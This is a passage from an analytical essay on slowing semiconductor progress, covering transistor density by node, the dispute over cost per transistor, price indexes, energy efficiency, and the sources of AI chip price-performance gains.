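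High profits give manufacturers a reason to build factories, and the new supply could reverse much of the price shock. A pure random walk would then forecast memory prices that are too high. But factories take time to build, and Micron expects supply to become even tighter in 2027 and 2028.

Short price declines have so far been poor predictors of later prices. Kundu (2026), in *DDR5 prices drop nearly 30%*, reported that the spot price of a DDR5 chip, the current generation of DRAM, had fallen to $37.20 in spring 2026. (Spot prices are for immediate purchases, a small part of the market.) By late November, a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $60.83, according to GSMinfo's *Ціни на пам’ять DDR4 нарешті почали знижуватися після рекордного подорожчання* (2026). Prices of the older DDR4 generation had begun to fall slightly, but DDR5 prices were still rising.

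### Breaks larger than those in the record

Farmer and Lafond did not model sudden changes in trend, but the periods they hindcast included several. Their error bars therefore allow for breaks of the size and frequency found in the sample, but not for larger ones. The sample is also mostly chemicals and metals, which makes it limited evidence about what might happen to computer chips.

A random walk with drift has no ceiling or floor. It uses the same average rate of improvement in every future year, even when a technology is close to a physical limit. If prices follow an S-shaped curve, its error bars will be centered on the wrong prices.

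A forecaster can add the risk of such a break separately. In the transistor example, suppose there is a 5% chance that prices stop falling after five years. If they do stop, the median improvement over the decade is 12-fold, which is below the corrected range's lower end of 14-fold. The possibility of a stop therefore adds about 2.5 percentage points, half of the 5%, to the chance of a result below the range. Ordinary shocks already account for about the same amount, so even this small chance of a complete stop roughly doubles the risk. A forecaster cannot estimate the chance of a stop from past volatility.

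## Has chip manufacturing slowed down?

Data from chips already in production show that progress has slowed by most measures, though at different times. Energy efficiency has improved more slowly since about 2000, processor clock rates stalled around 2004, and growth in transistor density slowed sharply after about 2020. Whether transistors have stopped getting cheaper is an older dispute, and the evidence on it is worse.

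### Transistor density from 45 nm to N2

Transistor density grows more slowly if each new node increases it by less or if nodes arrive further apart. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) found that Intel took an average of 2.9 years to shrink its smallest features by 30% between 1971 and 1994, and 1.9 years between 1994 and 2014. Intel's next node took about five years. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2021) dates its 14 nm process to 2014 and its 10 nm process to late 2019.

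That delay was mostly Intel's own, since TSMC was already making 7 nm chips for Apple in 2018. But TSMC's recent nodes have also come about three years apart. Semiconductor Digest dates N3, its 3 nm process, to late 2022. TrendForce's *TSMC Reveals N2 Nanosheet Details* (2024) put the start of mass production for N2, the 2 nm process, in the second half of 2025.

| Step | Period | Density gain | Doubling time |
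|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 45 nm to 32 nm | 2008–10 | 1.6-fold | 2.9 years |
| Intel, 32 nm to 22 nm | 2010–12 | 1.6-fold | 2.9 years |
| Intel, 22 nm to 14 nm | 2012–14 | 2.1-fold | 1.9 years |
| TSMC, 20 nm to 7 nm (Apple's A8 and A12) | 2014–18 | 3.7-fold | 2.1 years |
| TSMC, 7 nm to N3 (Apple's A12 and A17) | 2018–23 | 2.2-fold | 4.4 years |
| TSMC, N5 to N3E | 2020–23 | 1.3-fold | about 8 years |
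| TSMC, N3 to N2 | 2022–25 | at least 1.15-fold | 10 to 15 years |

The Intel rows come from figures the company showed its shareholders. Flamm is suspicious of them because the area per transistor fell by exactly 38% at every node from 130 nm to 22 nm, which looks more like a fitted trend than a set of measurements. Real chips give a wider range of doubling times. Intel's 22 nm Ivy Bridge processor of 2012 had 8.75 million transistors per square millimetre, which implies a doubling time of 2.4 years when compared with a 45 nm Core i7 of 2008, but 4.2 years when compared with a denser 45 nm chip, the Core 2 Duo of 2007.

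The Apple rows are the best evidence in the table because they compare finished phone processors. The last two rows are TSMC's claims for a typical whole chip. TSMC promises a gain of more than 1.15-fold for N2, which gives a doubling time of about 15 years counted from the first N3 process, or about 10 counted from N3E, a revised version that followed a year later. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* lists the 1.3-fold gain under a heading that compares N3E with N3. The gain is almost certainly over N5 instead, because the article's table shows less dense memory for N3E than for N3.

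Comparing the rows shows that most of the slowdown came after 2020. If density rose 2.2-fold from 7 nm to N3, and 1.3-fold of that came after N5, it must have risen about 1.7-fold in the two years from 7 nm to N5, a doubling time of 2.6 years. The evidence for the slowdown is limited to two steps by one manufacturer, and Intel's flat spell in the mid-1980s lasted almost as long. But TSMC makes the densest chips available, so no competitor is making up for its slowdown the way TSMC once made up for Intel's.

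### Why node names mislead

Node names don't reflect this slowdown because they have kept shrinking at the old pace. If "3" and "2" were lengths, moving from N3 to N2 would raise transistor density by a factor of (3/2)² = 2.25. The actual gain was about 1.15-fold. Going from 45 to 2 would raise density about 500-fold. Intel's 45 nm processors had about 3 to 4 million transistors per square millimetre, and a chip 15% denser than Apple's A17 would have about 210 million, which is 55 to 76 times as many.

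Process names aren't comparable between companies either. According to Flamm, people in the industry considered TSMC's "10 nm" process only half a generation ahead of Intel's 14 nm. SemiWiki, a website about the chip industry, compared 2 nm processes and put TSMC well ahead on the density of logic, the circuits that calculate, with Intel second and Samsung third. The comparison used estimated dimensions for Intel's process.

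### Why memory cells have stopped shrinking

Much of a processor's area is SRAM, the fast memory that holds data close to the logic. An SRAM cell usually stores one bit in six transistors. Engineers have made logic denser partly by rearranging it and using narrower transistors, but the SRAM cell was already close to the smallest arrangement that works. Its transistors must also match one another closely for the cell to keep its bit, and random differences between them matter more as they shrink.

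TSMC's SRAM cell covered 0.027 square micrometres at 7 nm and 0.021 at N5. Published figures for N2 conflict. Tom's Hardware gives 0.0175, while *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* (Lapedus) gives 0.021, which would mean the cell has not shrunk since N5 in 2020.

The second figure, 0.021 square micrometres, is more likely to be right. Tom's Hardware attributes the smaller one, 0.0175, to a paper that TSMC was about to present, but SemiWiki notes that the paper gives only the density of whole memory arrays, not the cell size. An array also contains circuits for reading and writing the cells. At 7 nm, cells alone would fit about 37 megabits into a square millimetre, and the array held 25, or 68% of that. Applying about the same percentage to N2's 38 megabits gives a cell of 0.0175, so someone may have calculated the smaller figure that way. Lapedus was reporting on a later presentation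 in which TSMC explained that its engineers had raised density by reducing the surrounding circuits. With a 0.021 cell, the array reaches 80% of the maximum density, so reducing those circuits further can add at most another 25%.

From 7 nm to N2, memory array density rose 1.5-fold in seven years, a doubling time of more than 11 years. This slow growth limits density gains for the whole chip. If memory covers half of a chip and does not shrink, doubling the density of the logic only reduces the total area to 75%, so overall density rises by a third.

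### The dispute over cost per transistor

Flamm shows why the cost of a transistor used to fall so reliably. Each new node halved the area of a transistor, while the cost of processing each unit of silicon area barely rose over long periods because manufacturers periodically moved to larger wafers, the silicon discs they cut into chips. Cost per transistor fell by 21% a year when a new node arrived every three years, and by almost 30% a year when one arrived every two.

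The last move to larger wafers came around 2002. Intel expected another at its 22 nm node, but it never happened. By Intel's index, processing a square millimetre cost about 2.5 times as much at 14 nm in 2014 as at 130 nm in 2002.

Many chip designers said that transistors stopped getting cheaper after the 28 nm node of 2011. Nvidia, AMD and other companies that pay outside factories to make their chips complained that costs were no longer falling as they had before. Nvidia and AMD kept their graphics processors at 28 nm for five years, skipping the next node. In 2015 Samsung's director of foundry marketing said that the cost per transistor had risen at 14 nm.

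Intel said the opposite, but it gave its shareholders two different histories. Flamm read the values off its charts and calculated the annual rates.

| Intel node | Fall in cost per transistor, 2012 version | 2015 version |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm (2004) | 31.5% a year | 12.0% a year |
| 65 nm (2006) | 30.1% | 15.6% |
| 45 nm (2007) | 27.9% | 18.1% |
| 32 nm (2010) | 17.9% | 14.2% |
| 22 nm (2012) | 18.3% | 13.0% |
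| 14 nm (2014) | no data | 19.2% |

The 2012 version shows a slowdown after 2007. The 2015 version removes it by making earlier progress look slower. Flamm thinks Intel probably changed its definition of density, from transistors counted on real chips to a theoretical figure that leaves out the extra space wiring needs. Even with the favourable version, progress slowed when the next node was delayed. Intel had forecast a 41% reduction at 10 nm, which would have been 21% a year if the process had arrived in 2017. It arrived in 2019, so the same reduction works out at 9.7% a year.

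Intel and its critics could both have been right, because they made chips in very different quantities. Printing a chip design requires a set of masks, the stencils for its circuit patterns. Flamm cites estimates of $450,000 to $700,000 for a set at 130 nm and $10 million to $18 million at 14 nm. For a product that needs 5,000 wafers, the 14 nm masks add $2,000 to $3,600 per wafer to a processing cost of roughly $6,000 to $10,000. They add less than $200 per wafer if the product needs 100,000 wafers. Intel sold perhaps 300 to 400 million processors in 2014, many of them from the same few designs.

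Customers with smaller orders had reason to stay on older nodes. In 2018 the manufacturer GlobalFoundries stopped developing a 7 nm process, saying that most of its customers had no plans to use one.

Public figures for the newest nodes come mainly from consultancies. Simon-Kucher's *The end of automatic cost decline* puts a TSMC wafer at roughly $20,000 for 3 nm and projects about $30,000 for 2 nm. If density rises 1.15-fold while the wafer price rises 1.5-fold, each transistor costs 30% more. Three years of 3% inflation would reduce that increase to about 19% in real terms. These are estimates of prices rather than manufacturing costs, so part of the increase may be TSMC's profit.

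Bajarin (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, using a private cost model in which cost per transistor is roughly flat up to N3E and rises from N2 onwards. Nobody outside his firm can check the model, and he warns that the direction is more certain than the amounts. The direction is still plausible, because the gain in density is so small that a wafer price rise of more than 15% is enough to make transistors more expensive.

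Inflation alone is a weaker argument. The industry analyst Hutcheson, in *Moore's Law broken?*, points out that 4% inflation adds 8.2% to costs over two years, so a node that raises density by only 7% must increase cost per transistor. That is correct in nominal terms, but if wafer prices rise only as fast as other prices, cost per transistor still falls by about 6.5% after adjusting for inflation.

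### How list prices can create an apparent slowdown

Government price statistics seem to offer independent evidence, since cheaper transistors should lead to cheaper chips. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded microprocessor prices falling about 50% a year in the late 1990s but only 3% a year from late 2011 to early 2015. It then stopped publishing the series, apparently for confidentiality reasons.

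The official figures probably come from a matched-model index, which follows the price of the same product from one period to the next. Suppose Intel sells a processor for $300 and a year later releases one that is 30% faster at the same price, while still selling the first for $300. The index doesn't change, although the price per unit of performance has fallen by 23%.

Intel became less likely to cut a desktop processor's list price soon after introducing it. Byrne and colleagues found that every desktop processor introduced in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within a year. That share fell to about 60% for processors introduced from 2004 to 2009, and to about 20% for later ones. They therefore used a hedonic index, which uses regression to estimate how price depends on a product's qualities and then measures how the price of a given quality changes. Measuring quality by scores on standard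 performance tests, they found that prices fell by 42% a year from 2009 to 2013, compared with 6% in the official index.

Flamm also built a hedonic index from Intel's list prices, but it agrees with the official one. His index fell about 50% a year from the end of 2001 to early 2004 and only 3.5% a year from late 2010 to 2014. To adjust for quality, he used each chip's features (including its design family, clock rate, number of cores, memory and power consumption) rather than test scores.

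The two results differ mainly because of this choice. Flamm argues that features affect what a chip costs to make as well as how fast it is, so leaving them out distorts the estimate. In a simulated market where the price for a given quality fell by $10, a regression using only speed estimated a fall of $75. He also cites a 2017 study by Sawyer and So, who added chip features to a regression like Byrne and colleagues' and got a much smaller decline.

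But Flamm's method can miss progress because his regression gives each design family its own price level. When Intel launches a better design at the old price and leaves its other prices alone, the regression shows no fall in price. Byrne and colleagues make the related point that clock rate no longer tracks performance.

A simpler calculation gives a rate between the two. According to Byrne and colleagues, the average list price of new processors fell by 11% a year from 2000 to 2013, while performance using several cores rose by 29% a year from 2004. Together, these rates imply that the price per unit of performance fell by about 31% a year (0.89 / 1.29 ≈ 0.69). Coyle and Hampton's halving time of 3.3 years for 2005 to 2015 corresponds to a fall of 19% a year. Both estimates suggest that the official index greatly exaggerated the slowdown, but neither supports a rate as high as 42%.

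Byrne and colleagues also suggested that Intel might have been giving large customers hidden discounts as chips aged. Flamm tested a version of this on the retail prices of 163 processors from 2000 to 2010 and found no change in their relationship to list prices after 2006. His retail data end just as list prices became most rigid, so they are weak evidence about the years in dispute.

None of these indexes isolates manufacturing, because prices also depend on competition. Intel began a campaign to raise its profit margins around 2010, when AMD was a much weaker rival than before. Memory chips are closer to a standard product, and the slowdown is clear in their prices. In Flamm's figures, the price of South Korea's DRAM exports fell by 38% a year from 2005 to 2011 and then rose by 2% a year until 2016, well before the recent shortage.

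### Koomey's law and its slowing

Energy efficiency has one of the longest and smoothest records in computing. Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, found that the number of computations per unit of electricity had doubled about every 1.57 years for more than six decades. This trend is known as Koomey's law.

Jonathan Koomey and Sam Naffziger reported in Electronic Design in 2016 that the doubling time for efficiency had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000. They compared a 100-fold gain per decade at the old rate with a 16-fold gain at the new one, using rounded doubling times of 1.5 and 2.5 years. The measured times give 83-fold and 14-fold gains, so efficiency after ten years at the new rate is about a sixth of what the old rate would have produced.

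These figures apply to computers running at full speed, but most computers rarely do. For servers tested from 2009 to 2016, efficiency at full load doubled every 2.9 years, while efficiency at 10% load, which is closer to ordinary office use, doubled every 1.7 years. Engineers achieved the faster improvement at low load largely by designing machines to switch off idle parts.

Savings from cutting idle power are limited by the power a computer uses when busy. Suppose a laptop uses 50 watts for the 2% of the time when it is busy and 5 watts otherwise, an average of 5.9 watts. Cutting idle power to half a watt reduces the average to 1.5 watts, a fourfold improvement. Eliminating idle power completely would then save only a third of the remaining 1.5 watts, because the other watt comes from computing at full load.

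TSMC's latest process, N2, uses 30% less power than N3 at the same speed. That is a 1.43-fold gain in efficiency over about three years, or a doubling time of almost six years. But SemiWiki reports that TSMC also claims a gain of more than 140-fold in "energy-efficient compute" between its 28 nm process and N2. Over roughly 14 years, that would be a doubling every two years. Seven steps as large as the latest would provide only a 12-fold gain, so the larger figure probably also includes improvements in chip design and packaging. Efficiency can therefore keep improving faster than the manufacturing process does, but no public update of Koomey's series confirms the rate.

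### Clock rates and the turn to many cores

Growth in clock rates slowed more abruptly than anything else. Intel's clock rates rose every year until about 2004, when the end of Dennard scaling made chips running at higher frequencies too hot to cool cheaply. Its next designs had lower clock rates. Horowitz (2014) reported that supply voltages for peak performance remained at about 0.9 to 1.1 volts. Flamm (2021) reported that Intel had shipped nothing faster than 4 gigahertz until very recently.

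Putting several cores on each chip and completing more instructions per clock cycle slowed the decline in performance growth but did not stop it. Flamm measured how fast the performance of Intel's desktop processors grew, using tests from SPEC, a non-profit that sets standard benchmarks.

| Period | Growth on whole-number tasks | Growth on tasks with fractional numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 58% a year | 64% a year |
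| 2000–04 | 33% | 34% |
| 2005–16 | 17% | 25% |

On whole-number tasks, the doubling time rose from 1.5 years to 4.4. These tests run one task at a time. When a processor uses all its cores to run many independent tasks at once, Flamm finds growth of about 25% a year after 2005.

Extra cores help less when part of a program has to run in sequence, a limit known as Amdahl's law. If that part takes 10% of the running time on one core, eight cores make the program 4.7 times as fast, 64 cores make it 8.8 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it ten times as fast. Graphics and AI involve far more work that can run in parallel, so their chips gain more from additional transistors.

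Heat also limits how many cores can run at full speed together. An N2 chip can run 15% faster than an N3 chip at the same power, which is just under 5% a year over three years. A designer who takes the whole speed gain has to give up the 30% power saving.

### Which version of Moore's law has ended

| Measure | Earlier rate | Recent rate | Confidence that it slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | Doubled every 2 to 3 years (2008–18) | Doubles every 8 to 15 years (since 2020) | High, but the rate rests on two nodes from one company |
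| Cost per transistor | Fell 20–30% a year | Fell about 10% a year at Intel (2014–19); probably rose at N2 | Moderate, because recent figures are estimates |
| Quality-adjusted processor prices | Fell 40–50% a year (early 2000s) | Fell between 3.5% and 42% a year (about 2009–14) | Low |
| Energy efficiency at full load | Doubled every 1.57 years (to 2000) | Doubled every 2.6 to 2.9 years (to 2016) | High to 2016, low afterwards |
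| Clock rate | Roughly doubled with each chip generation (1990s) | Almost no growth after 2004 | High |
| Speed on single tasks | Grew about 60% a year (1995–2000) | Grew 17–25% a year (2005–16) | High |

Whether Moore's law has ended depends on which of these the term refers to. Moore's 1975 forecast was about the number of components on a chip, and by that measure the law is still close to schedule. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's Rubin has 336 billion in 2026. That is 27 doublings in 55 years, or about one every two years. Counting only one of Rubin's two main dies would roughly halve its transistor count and raise the average doubling time to 2.1 years.

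Moore's law has ended if it means that density doubles every two years. Even before 2014, Intel's nodes only sometimes met that standard, and no node since 2020 has come close. David House's version, in which performance doubles every 18 months, ended in the early 2000s, when growth in single-task performance fell to about 33% a year.

The economic version of Moore's law requires each new node to make transistors cheaper. For companies with small orders, it may have ended after 28 nm, and for large customers it probably ended with N2. Hutcheson recalls that Moore expected the law to fail if the cost of a given area of silicon rose by more than 30%. The estimated increase from N3 to N2 is 50%.

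## Do AI chips follow the same trend?

Transistor density now doubles every eight years or more, and the newest transistors probably cost more than the ones before them. But Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years (90% interval 1.4 to 2.3 years). Much of this gain came from sources other than smaller or cheaper transistors, and some of those sources are close to running out.

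### How Epoch AI measured price-performance

After adjusting performance for bit width and prices for inflation, Epoch AI calculated for each quarter:

performance per dollar = Σ(performance of chip × units sold) / Σ(price of chip × units sold)

The average performance per dollar weights each chip by its share of spending. In the last quarter of 2025, 53% of spending went on Nvidia's GB300, which delivered 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as the company's older H100 at its 2025 price. Another 26% went on the GB200, at 1.76 times, and the other 21% on chips that averaged about 3.0 times. The weighted average was therefore 0.53 × 2.33 + 0.26 × 1.76 + 0.21 × 3.0, or about 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar.

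This average can rise even if no chip gets better. The H100's score rose from 0.80 to 1.00 in under three years because its estimated price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 while inflation reduced the value of the dollar. Without the inflation adjustment, the overall growth rate is 45% a year.

The prices are rough. Most AI chips have no list price, so Epoch AI estimated one from reported deals and executives' statements. For every chip except the H100, it used the same price in all quarters. The prices also exclude the cost of servers, networks and buildings. The peak performance figures come from specification sheets, and real programs usually fall well short of them.

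Valuing Google's and Amazon's chips at procurement cost raises the level of the average but hardly affects its growth, since repeating the fit with only the five Nvidia products that Epoch AI lists separately gives 48% a year. A bigger concern is that the confidence interval is probably too narrow. Epoch AI calculated it by resampling the data, but neighbouring quarters are not independent evidence, because buyers in both were choosing from much the same chips.

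### One jump inside a three-year average

The table shows the average for selected quarters, calculated from Epoch AI's figures for each chip. It also shows the share of spending that went to the GB200 and GB300, Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

| Quarter | Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 2023 Q4 | 0.89 | 0% |
| 2024 Q2 | 0.98 | 0% |
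| 2024 Q4 | 1.29 | 20% |
| 2025 Q1 | 1.60 | 47% |
| 2025 Q2 | 1.96 | 60% |
| 2025 Q3 | 2.27 | 72% |
| 2025 Q4 | 2.32 | 79% |

Performance per dollar grew by about 6% a year until mid-2024, then doubled in the following year. By the last quarter of 2025 most buyers had switched to Blackwell, and average performance per dollar rose by only 2% in three months. The next large increase would have to come from a new generation, such as Nvidia's Rubin.

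US export controls explain part of the flat stretch. Because of them, Nvidia sold Chinese customers a weaker chip, the H20, which delivered only about a third as much performance per dollar as the H100. The H20 made up about 10% of spending in the second quarter of 2024. Excluding it raises growth over the flat stretch to about 12% a year.

Extended for ten years, the 6% rate would give a 1.8-fold improvement, the fast year's rate 1,000-fold, and the 49% average 54-fold.

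### Earlier estimates and a nine-year check

Epoch AI's earlier estimates were lower. Rahman (2024) found that performance per dollar improved around 30% each year, and Epoch AI later put the rate at 37%. The 37% estimate used leading GPUs at their release dates, regardless of how well they sold. It priced each GPU at an eighth of the price of an eight-GPU server, so it included some of the server and networking costs, and it adjusted for inflation with a producer price index rather than a consumer price index.

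Using a different inflation index can explain only a few of the 12 percentage points between 37% and 49%. Adjusting for consumer prices added about four points to the newer figure, so the gap would shrink by that much if the producer index had stayed flat. Including the server would lower the growth rate only if the rest of the server became more expensive relative to the GPUs. The choice of years probably matters more, because one large jump within three years can easily make the average unusual. The first and last quarters alone imply growth of 40%, and 37% lies just inside the newer interval of 36% to 66%. The two estimates therefore don't show that progress has sped up.

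A comparison over nine years supports a rate near 49%. The GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2016, and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so it is about 37 times as cost-effective. That is a continuous growth rate of 0.40 (ln 37 / 9), or 49% a year. The exact match is partly luck, since using eight years would give 57% and using ten would give 43%.

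The H100, which Nvidia began selling in 2022, divides these nine years into two periods. The GB300 delivers 2.9 times as much performance per dollar as the H100 did in early 2023, so the improvement from the P100 to the H100 was about 13-fold. Performance per dollar grew by roughly 50% a year in both periods. AI chips have therefore improved at a fairly steady average rate across generations, though buyers got the gains in bursts.

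### How AI chips outran transistor density

Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. An ordinary processor core needs many instructions to do this. A matrix unit, which Nvidia calls a tensor core, multiplies whole blocks of numbers at once. Multiplying two blocks of 4 × 4 numbers takes 64 multiplications, but the unit fetches only 32 numbers. Two blocks of 16 × 16 take 4,096 multiplications and 512 numbers, so the unit uses each number four times as often. The chip spends less time and energy on moving data and issuing instructions, and more on arithmetic.

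AI chips have also become faster by using less precise numbers. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), common number formats for AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and halving the precision roughly doubles the number of operations per second. Multiplying shorter numbers takes smaller circuits, and storing them takes less memory.

Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that performance at a fixed precision of 16 bits grew by 36% a year, excluding the gains from tensor cores and new number formats. Nine years at that rate would make a chip 16 times as fast, compared with the roughly 200-fold gain from the P100 to the GB300. The remaining factor of about 12 is close to the earlier tenfold estimate for specialised features. This calculation is rough because it compares a trend across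 many chips with the difference between two of them.

Nvidia's recent chips also became faster by getting bigger and using more power. The table uses Epoch AI's January 2026 estimates, with prices not adjusted for inflation. Speeds are for 8-bit operations. The A100, H100, B200 and B300 are single processors, and the last two are used in the GB200 and GB300.

| Chip | First sold | Speed (H100 = 1) | Power | Price | Speed per watt (H100 = 1) | Speed per dollar (H100 = 1) |
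|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 0.32 | 400 W | $12,000 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| H100 | 2022 | 1 | 700 W | $25,000 | 1 | 1 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2.5 | 1,200 W | $37,000 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| B300 | 2025 | 2.5 | 1,400 W | $43,000 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The B200 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100, but it has two large dies where the H100 has one. Each die is only about 26% faster than the H100's, roughly in line with its 30% increase in transistors. Most of the gain in speed therefore came from using twice as much silicon. Speed per dollar rose because the price went up by only 48%.

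The B300 costs 16% more than the B200 and is no faster at 8-bit arithmetic. Its main advantages are more memory and much faster 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's measure of performance per dollar fully counts the 4-bit speed, so the GB300 scores about a third higher than the GB200. For a buyer who needs 8-bit arithmetic, the GB300 offers about 14% less performance per dollar.

If the GB300 is valued at its 8-bit speed, fitted growth from 2023 to 2025 falls from the headline 49% a year to about 40%, and performance per dollar stops rising in the last quarter of 2025. Which figure is more useful depends on how soon developers can use 4-bit numbers for most of their work. Epoch AI found that new formats took three to four years to come into wide use in past cycles, so buyers may not get the full benefit of 4-bit speed until about 2028.

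Precision also complicates longer comparisons. *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the improvement in performance per dollar from the P100 to the H100 at 17-fold, while the bit-adjusted data imply 13-fold. The paper appears to count an 8-bit operation as equal to a 16-bit one, which roughly doubles the H100's advantage. It also appears not to adjust for inflation, and that omission offsets part of the increase.

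### Which gains can be repeated

Lower numerical precision is the clearest example of a gain that runs out. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit. Those two would together raise speed about fourfold. Epoch AI thinks there is little or no room to go lower than 4 bits, because models need sufficiently precise numbers.

Moving matrix multiplication from ordinary cores to matrix units was also largely a one-time step. Engineers can still improve the units and give them more of the chip's area, but once the units do most of the arithmetic, further speedups have to come mainly from more transistors or more efficient ones.

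Designers can keep adding silicon, but each doubling costs more than the last. Epoch AI estimates that logic dies, the parts that do the arithmetic, made up only 13–14% of AI chips' component costs in 2024 and 2025. Suppose a chip's components cost $100, including $14 for logic, and that performance doubles whenever the logic does. The first doubling raises the total cost to $114, so performance per dollar of components rises 1.75-fold. A second doubling raises the cost to $142 and brings a further 1.6-fold gain, and a third raises it to $198 and brings a 1.4-fold gain. The total improvement can't exceed about sevenfold unless logic gets cheaper. In practice the limit would come sooner, because larger chips also need more packaging and memory.

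Chips can keep drawing more power only while data centres can supply that power and cool the chips. The B300 uses 3.5 times as much power as the A100 did five years earlier, and another such increase would bring the power per chip to almost 5,000 watts. More power makes a chip faster, but it doesn't reduce the electricity used per operation.

Energy efficiency has improved more slowly than price-performance as Epoch AI measures it. *What you need to know about AI chips* gives both a growth rate of 40% a year and a doubling time of 2.7 years, but that doubling time implies growth of only 29% a year. Its example of a roughly threefold gain in four years, from the A100 to the B200, works out to 32% a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the efficiency of whole systems grew 34% a year, almost entirely because of more efficient chips. Growth of about a third a year therefore fits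 the evidence better than 40%.

A pessimistic forecaster would assume that no new source of improvement replaces specialisation and lower precision. At the fixed-precision rate, the P100 would have become 16 times as fast in nine years. At 5.5 times the price, performance per dollar would have only tripled, growing about 13% a year. This rate is probably too low for a forecast, because designers have often found new sources of improvement and part of the price increase may have come from higher profit margins. But the gap between 13% and 49% gives a sense of how much of the growth came from changes that may not be available again.

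### Memory and bandwidth

A chip can reach its peak speed only if data arrive fast enough. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every token, the chip has to read from memory the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. How much this slows the chip depends on how many users it serves at once.

Suppose a chip can perform 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and read 4 trillion bytes a second, so it can do 500 operations per byte it reads. When it runs a language model for one user, each one-byte weight is used in only two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the chip runs at 0.4% of its peak. If it handles 250 users at once, it can use each weight 250 times per read and reach the full 500 operations per byte. In practice, it also has to read stored data about each conversation, which other users can't share. When memory reads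 limit the chip's speed, doubling its peak operations per second would not make it faster.

Epoch AI reports that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million terabytes a second, and that this total has grown 4.1-fold a year. The growth estimate ranges from 4.0-fold to 4.5-fold depending on which versions of each chip customers are assumed to have bought. A running total that starts in 2022 grows faster at first than the yearly sales it adds up, so comparing this rate with the growth in computing power, which looks slower, can mislead.

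An index that counts memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic gives more direct evidence. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Capacity for this kind of work rose about 1.8-fold per unit of peak computing power, so a measure based on peak operations would have understated progress. One year is too short to tell whether this gain will continue, and it may be another jump between generations.

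Faster memory has been expensive. The AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM placed next to the processor.

| Share of component costs | 2024 Q1 | 2025 Q4 |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 52% | 63% |
| Logic dies | about 13–14% | about 13–14% |
| Advanced packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Other components | 15% | 9% |

Spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Buyers spent roughly $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, so components accounted for about 27 cents of each dollar, including less than 4 cents for logic dies and about 17 cents for memory. The component and chip totals don't cover exactly the same companies, but the difference is too small to change these shares much.

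These shares help explain why AI chips could get cheaper per operation while transistors hardly did. Wafer prices may rise 50% at the 2 nm process. If the cost of logic dies rose as much, the price of an AI chip would rise by only about 2%, assuming sellers passed on just the extra cost. If HBM prices doubled, the chip's price would rise by about 17%, cancelling almost five months of progress at 49% a year. Memory prices jumped in early 2026, after Epoch AI's price-performance data end, so its estimate leaves out their effect. A cut in Nvidia's profit margin could have a larger effect, lowering chip prices.

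### Better chips and bigger budgets

Better chips account for only part of the growth in AI computing. Epoch AI estimates that training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, has grown fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Each dollar therefore bought about 43% more training compute every year (5/3.5 ≈ 1.43).

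Because the two factors multiply, the way to compare them is by their logarithms:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Natural logarithm | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigger budgets | 3.5-fold | 1.25 | 78% |
| More compute per dollar | 1.43-fold | 0.36 | 22% |
| Training compute | 5-fold | 1.61 | 100% |

Using the 49% measured from chip sales instead of 43% raises the share of growth in training compute due to better chips to 25%. Epoch AI's 90% interval for price-performance corresponds to a share between 19% and 31%. An error in the growth rate of training compute would probably matter less. The share would be 29% if training compute grew fourfold a year instead of fivefold, and 22% if it grew sixfold. This calculation counts longer training runs as bigger budgets, because a developer who uses the same chips for longer pays for more chip time.

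Other data give similar results. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, doubling every nine months, while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year. Better value for money therefore accounted for about 31% of the growth in performance. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data-centre power tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year. More efficient hardware accounted for about a fifth of that growth, and more electricity for the rest.

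The share can vary widely from year to year. The figures below come from adding up Epoch AI's quarterly data on chip sales.

| Change in yearly sales | Spending | Performance per dollar | Computing power sold | Share from better value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 3.1-fold | 1.23-fold | 3.8-fold | 15% |
| 2024 to 2025 | 1.6-fold | 1.91-fold | 3.1-fold | 57% |

Blackwell arrived as growth in spending slowed, so growth in total computing power fell much less than either component changed. A smooth curve for total computing power can therefore hide large changes in the factors behind it.

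The total has not followed a single exponential either. In January 2026, Epoch AI fitted one trend to quarterly sales since 2022 and found that the computing power sold grew 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. By October it had split the record into two periods. It now estimates that sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the first version of ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's H100. Since 2024 they have grown 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Over five years, yearly sales would grow almost 400-fold at the January rate, compared with about 100-fold at the rate since 2024.

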